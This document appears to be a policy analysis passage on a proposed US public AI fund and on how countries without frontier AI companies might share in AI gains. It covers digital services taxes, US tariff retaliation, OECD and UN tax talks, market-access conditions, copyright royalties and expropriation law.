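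Congress could still make the fund harder for one president to control. New commissioners would need the Senate's approval, though the president might challenge the requirement to choose them from congressional leaders' lists. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before a commission can act. The bill allows up to four of the seven commissioners to come from one party, so requiring five votes would prevent one party's commissioners from acting alone.

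A president who dismissed the other three could then prevent the fund from voting at all, which would benefit a founder. In the earlier example of a separated Meta AI company, Zuckerberg would have about 30% of all votes. If the fund did not cast its 50%, he would again have about 61% of the votes cast, provided the company's rules allowed a meeting with so many votes absent.

Congress could instead put the shares in a private trust. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed the government's nearly 80% stake in AIG in a trust with three independent trustees. But each public goal Congress gave such trustees would make their work look more like executive power.

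### Whether other safeguards would work

With non-voting shares, the government could not choose directors, but it would still profit from lenient regulation. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* notes that a large government shareholder without votes "still has the regulator's phone." Non-voting shares also remove the public voice that Wilkins and Tucker want. They suit a fund meant only to raise money, especially a small one.

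Publishing the fund's votes would help outsiders notice political favoritism, though Sanders's bill requires this only once a quarter. Norway's fund publishes its voting intentions five days before a shareholder meeting, early enough for people to object. Neither kind of disclosure would reveal a private call from an official to a chief executive. The bill also requires yearly reports on the positions the fund takes inside boardrooms, but it exempts confidential information that could affect share prices. This exemption could cover many of the most important decisions, such as whether to delay a model.

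The ban on coordinating competitors is hard to apply because it covers any use of votes that "has the effect of coordinating" how competing companies behave, even if nobody intended it. If the fund made OpenAI and Anthropic both delay models until they passed the same safety test, it might break the ban while doing what Sanders wants. An existing law, the Clayton Act, generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, but the American Action Forum points out that different directors would still represent the same owner. Common safety standards would be easier to defend if a regulator imposed them openly on every company, including those in which the government owned no shares.

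The bill also bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. That protects the fund's money, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from the general budget. It would face more pressure to do so if the company's shares helped pay for everyone's yearly check.

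## What countries without frontier AI companies can claim

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and the American plans for a public AI fund would pay them nothing. A government in Kenya or Portugal can tax what an American or Chinese AI company sells to its residents, but it can't tax a founder who lives in California, choose a Delaware company's directors or make that company issue shares. Ordinary profit taxes don't help much, because an AI company can record most of its profit in other countries.

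Rich countries can claim part of the gains by buying shares in AI companies. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, but 1% of the company would cost about $15 billion, more than Sierra Leone produces in a year. A few countries also earn a lot by supplying the industry. The Netherlands taxes the profits of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Countries can also tax the electricity used by the data centers they host, but Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies may move their computing to wherever taxes are lowest.

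### Taxing sales to local customers

A digital services tax applies to a large company's local revenue from certain online services. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that criticizes these taxes, points out that a company owes the tax even if it makes no profit, because the tax is based on revenue. The tax is therefore one of the few ways a foreign government can collect anything from OpenAI while the company is losing money.

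Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria collected about $3.6 billion from digital services taxes in 2025, according to CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA is a trade group that lobbies against the taxes, but it takes most of its figures from governments. Britain's 2% tax raised the most, $1.25 billion, or about $18 per resident.

Little of that money comes from AI subscriptions. European governments designed these taxes for online advertising, marketplaces, social media and the sale of user data. France's 3% tax would probably apply to the ads that ChatGPT now shows, but not to a law firm's subscription to Claude. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, accordingly lists a tax on AI revenue separately from a digital services tax and a token tax. Colombia's tax is broader. Foreign companies there can pay either a 10% withholding tax or 3% of their income from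 digital services, according to PwC.

If the European Union extended a 3% tax to all AI sales, it would raise about $650 million a year from OpenAI and Anthropic, or $1.44 per EU resident. This assumes that the two companies together sell about $108 billion a year, their third-quarter pace, and that a fifth of those sales are in the EU. EU countries already collect far more from consumers through value-added tax. On a subscription that costs €20 a month before tax, France charges €4 in value-added tax, while a 3% digital services tax would be 60 cents.

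In theory, the company pays a digital services tax and the customer pays a value-added tax. Economists haven't settled whether that is true, according to EconoFact's *The US*. If companies pass the tax on, a government that wanted a share of American profits ends up taxing only its own residents. Google responded to the British and Austrian taxes by adding 2% and 5% to advertisers' bills there, matching the tax rates. AI companies might find this harder while customers can easily switch between similar tools, but a tax that covered all of them would raise every competitor's costs at once.

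### American retaliation

On November 21, 2026, European Council President António Costa proposed a 3% EU-wide digital services tax to help fund the EU budget from 2028. It would cover advertising, marketplaces and user data, and apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide sales and €50 million in digital revenue in the EU. *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission expects the tax to raise about €5.9 billion a year, which is about €13 per resident.

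The US State Department promptly rejected the idea. Trump had already threatened in June a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax, and wrote that the tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

He may not be able to do this as quickly as he promised. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law. *签了协议也没用？* (龙, 2026) reported that White House officials said they would instead use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation first. World trade rules are another obstacle, at least in theory. Cipollini (2025) argues that digital services taxes may well discriminate against American companies in practice, but that the United States has undermined the World Trade Organization, the body that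 could rule on the question.

Even an unlikely tariff can deter governments from adopting a small tax, though. The EU sold roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If a 100% tariff would cost Europeans €100 billion in lost income, a 6% chance of it would amount to an expected loss of €6 billion, more than Costa's tax is projected to raise in a year.

Prime Minister Mark Carney dropped Canada's 3% digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and the day before companies were due to make their first payments. India had abolished its levies on foreign digital companies by that April, while it was also negotiating with the United States. Turkey cut its rate from 7.5% to 5% in 2026 and will cut it to 2.5% in 2027, according to Euronews (2026). Trump threatened Britain with a large tariff in April 2026, but its tax was still in force in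 July.

A single EU member state can block a new tax. Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant, while France, Italy, Spain and Denmark support taxes of this kind (Kitson, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, 2026). After a summit on November 26, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026). But the leaders left without a budget deal and hope to reach one in December (Executive Digest, *Reunião termina sem acordo mas foi passo necessário para aval em dezembro*, 2026).

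### The OECD and UN tax talks

Governments tried to replace these taxes with an agreement negotiated through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Part of it, known as Pillar One, would have let countries tax some of the profits that large foreign companies earn from their residents. It covers companies with more than €20 billion in sales and a profit margin above 10%. A quarter of the profit above that margin would go to the countries where the customers are, roughly in proportion to sales:

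Profit a country can tax = 25% × (worldwide profit − 10% of worldwide sales) × country's share of sales

Suppose an AI company has €60 billion in worldwide sales, including €1.2 billion in a country that taxes profits at 25%. Of those local sales, €100 million come from ads.

| Tax | Owed if the company makes a loss | Owed if its profit margin is 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% on local ads only | €3 million | €3 million |
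| 3% on all local AI sales | €36 million | €36 million |
| Pillar One | Nothing | €15 million |

Pillar One would raise more money than a 3% tax on all AI sales only if the company's profit margin was above 58%. Its main attraction was avoiding a trade fight with the United States. Several European countries had agreed to drop their digital services taxes once Pillar One took effect, and the United States had suspended its tariff threats in return. The Tax Foundation (2026) notes that Pillar One can't take effect without US ratification, which it never received, and that the agreement to hold off on tariffs has lapsed.

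The other part of the agreement, a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits, is in force in many countries. Suppose a multinational records €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country can collect the €10 million needed to reach 15% by charging a local top-up tax. If it doesn't, other countries where the multinational operates can collect it.

American companies won an exemption from most of this. Congress dropped Section 899, a proposed retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair, after the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed in June 2025 to spare American companies. In January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the wider talks accepted what the OECD calls a "side by side" arrangement. Other countries can no longer collect the shortfall from American groups, but each can still charge its own top-up tax on the profits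 that a group's local subsidiary records (EY, 2026).

Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describe these local taxes as the cornerstone for protecting tax revenue, particularly in developing countries. The taxes help places such as Ireland, where American technology companies record large profits. They raise nothing from an AI company that has customers in a country but no subsidiary there, because it has no local profits to top up.

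Developing countries are therefore looking to the United Nations, where every member can take part. A draft published in July 2026 would give countries the right to tax payments to foreign companies for automated digital services, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). Negotiators haven't agreed on a rate, but at 5%, a Kenyan business that owed a foreign AI company $100 would send it $95 and pay $5 to the Kenyan government. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025 and wouldn't be bound by the result.

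Kenya already taxes foreign digital companies without waiting for a UN agreement. It treats 10% of a company's Kenyan sales as profit and taxes that at 30%, which comes to 3% of sales. Kenya has no income tax treaty with the United States that would restrict this tax. A UN agreement would mainly give such taxes a common form and make it harder for the United States to pressure countries individually.

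### Conditions on market access

A government can also make payment or local investment a condition of doing business. In October 2024, Indonesia blocked sales of the iPhone 16 because Apple had not met the country's local content rules. Apple first offered to invest about $10 million, and Indonesia lifted the ban only after Apple promised several hundred million.

South Africa goes further, requiring a company that wants a telecommunications license to be at least 30% owned by people from groups that apartheid disadvantaged. Musk refused to bring SpaceX's Starlink internet service to the country on those terms, and in 2025 the communications minister moved to let companies offer local investment instead.

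The EU has a much larger market to bargain with, but it has mostly used that leverage to demand safety and transparency, backed by fines under laws such as the AI Act. In August 2026 it put ChatGPT under its stricter rules for the largest online services, as Digital Journal's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported. Those services pay a yearly fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so OpenAI would owe nothing as long as it makes a loss.

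A company will accept a country's condition if staying is worth more than leaving, and if it isn't too worried that other countries will copy the demand. In 2023, Canada passed a law requiring Google and Meta to pay news publishers for linking to their work. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta stopped showing news in Canada. An AI company could cut off a small country just as easily, and the country's own businesses would suffer.

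### Payments for data and creative work

Copyright gives people outside the United States a claim that doesn't depend on where a company has its headquarters. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in nine German songs because its models had memorized the lyrics. The next month, a committee appointed by India's government proposed letting AI companies train on any lawfully obtained work in return for compulsory royalties based on their revenue.

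Such royalties would do little for countries whose languages are rare online. If Anthropic paid 5% of its sales for training data, it would pay about $3.4 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. Text in a language that made up 0.1% of the total would earn about $3.4 million a year, and most of that would presumably go to authors and publishers rather than to the public.

### Whether another country could take the shares

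European law permits compulsory transfers more readily than the US Constitution does. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects property but lets governments take it in the public interest. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a government has struck a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights.

In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the compensation Britain paid when it nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. Britain based the payments on what the owners' shares would have been worth on the stock market over the six months ending in February 1974. Between then and nationalization, prices in Britain rose by more than 70% and some of the companies grew. The owners argued that they had received a fraction of the real value. The court held that a government must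 normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but that economic reform or social justice can justify paying less than the market price.

Calling a transfer a tax would give a European government more, but still limited, freedom. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the same court ruled against a 98% tax on part of a dismissed civil servant's severance pay, even though the tax took only about half of the full payment. A European government that took half of a company for nothing would probably lose in court too.

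Foreign owners have stronger protection. The judges in *Lithgow* held that the convention's reference to international law, which traditionally requires fuller compensation, protects only foreigners. One reason was that foreigners have no vote in the country that takes their property. Many investment treaties also let foreign investors take a government to arbitration. Russia destroyed the oil company Yukos with enormous tax bills, and in 2014 arbitrators ordered the government to pay the company's main shareholders about $50 billion, which it refused to do.

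These treaties could also complicate Sanders's plan. The South Korean company SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. Under the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States, a Korean investor can challenge an American tax as an expropriation unless both governments' tax officials agree within six months that it isn't one.

The law hardly matters for most countries, because they have so little to take. France could nationalize Mistral, its leading AI company, but not OpenAI. If Ireland took half of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, it would own half of a business that sells a service supplied from California, and OpenAI could stop supplying that service.

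### Sharing money and sharing access

Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, describe three ways to share AI's benefits in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). Countries could receive money from AI, access to AI systems, or resources such as computing power to build and adapt their own.

Money is the most flexible thing these countries can claim, since a government can spend it on clinics as easily as on chips. But even a very large sum comes to little per person when divided among everyone alive. If Sanders's $7 trillion fund paid out 5% a year to the whole world, each person would get a little over $40, compared with about $1,030 if it paid only Americans. That $40 is still about two weeks' spending for someone living on $3 a day, so a global payment would do the most good if it went only to the poorest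 people. A windfall clause or the OpenAI Foundation could direct money to them.

Current proposals are far more modest. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. Its target is $3 billion in voluntary contributions, which is about 16 days of Anthropic's sales, or less than 50 cents for each person in those countries.

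Giving access to models costs companies less than giving cash, and access has already spread much further. Anyone with an internet connection can use a free chatbot, but about 2.2 billion people had no connection in 2025. Access is also easy to withdraw, and foreign users of Fable 5 lost theirs in June 2026. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but running one for millions of people takes a lot of computing power.

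Some governments are trying to build that capacity. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to back domestic AI companies and reduce its dependence on foreign ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing. A country with Britain's budget can pay to run research and some public services on its own machines, but it can't match the frontier companies with a fund of this size.

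### Who would have to agree

A country can tax local sales if its own legislature approves and it is willing to risk tariffs. An EU-wide tax would need the agreement of all 27 governments. Congress would have to approve both Pillar One and any plan to send part of an American fund abroad, and in July 2025 it canceled about $8 billion in foreign aid. Legislators who answer to American voters have little reason to give foreigners a claim on American profits unless they get something in return.

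Other countries have customers, chip-making equipment, electricity and data that AI companies need, and the United States wants these countries' help in keeping advanced chips away from China. Countries could ask for more if they negotiated together, because a company might be willing to leave Kenya but not Africa, India and Brazil all at once.

The United States and China also compete to supply AI to other countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, while Chinese companies give away open-weight models. Both governments can therefore see cheap access as a way to win influence, but a cash payment would leave the recipient country free to buy AI from the other side.
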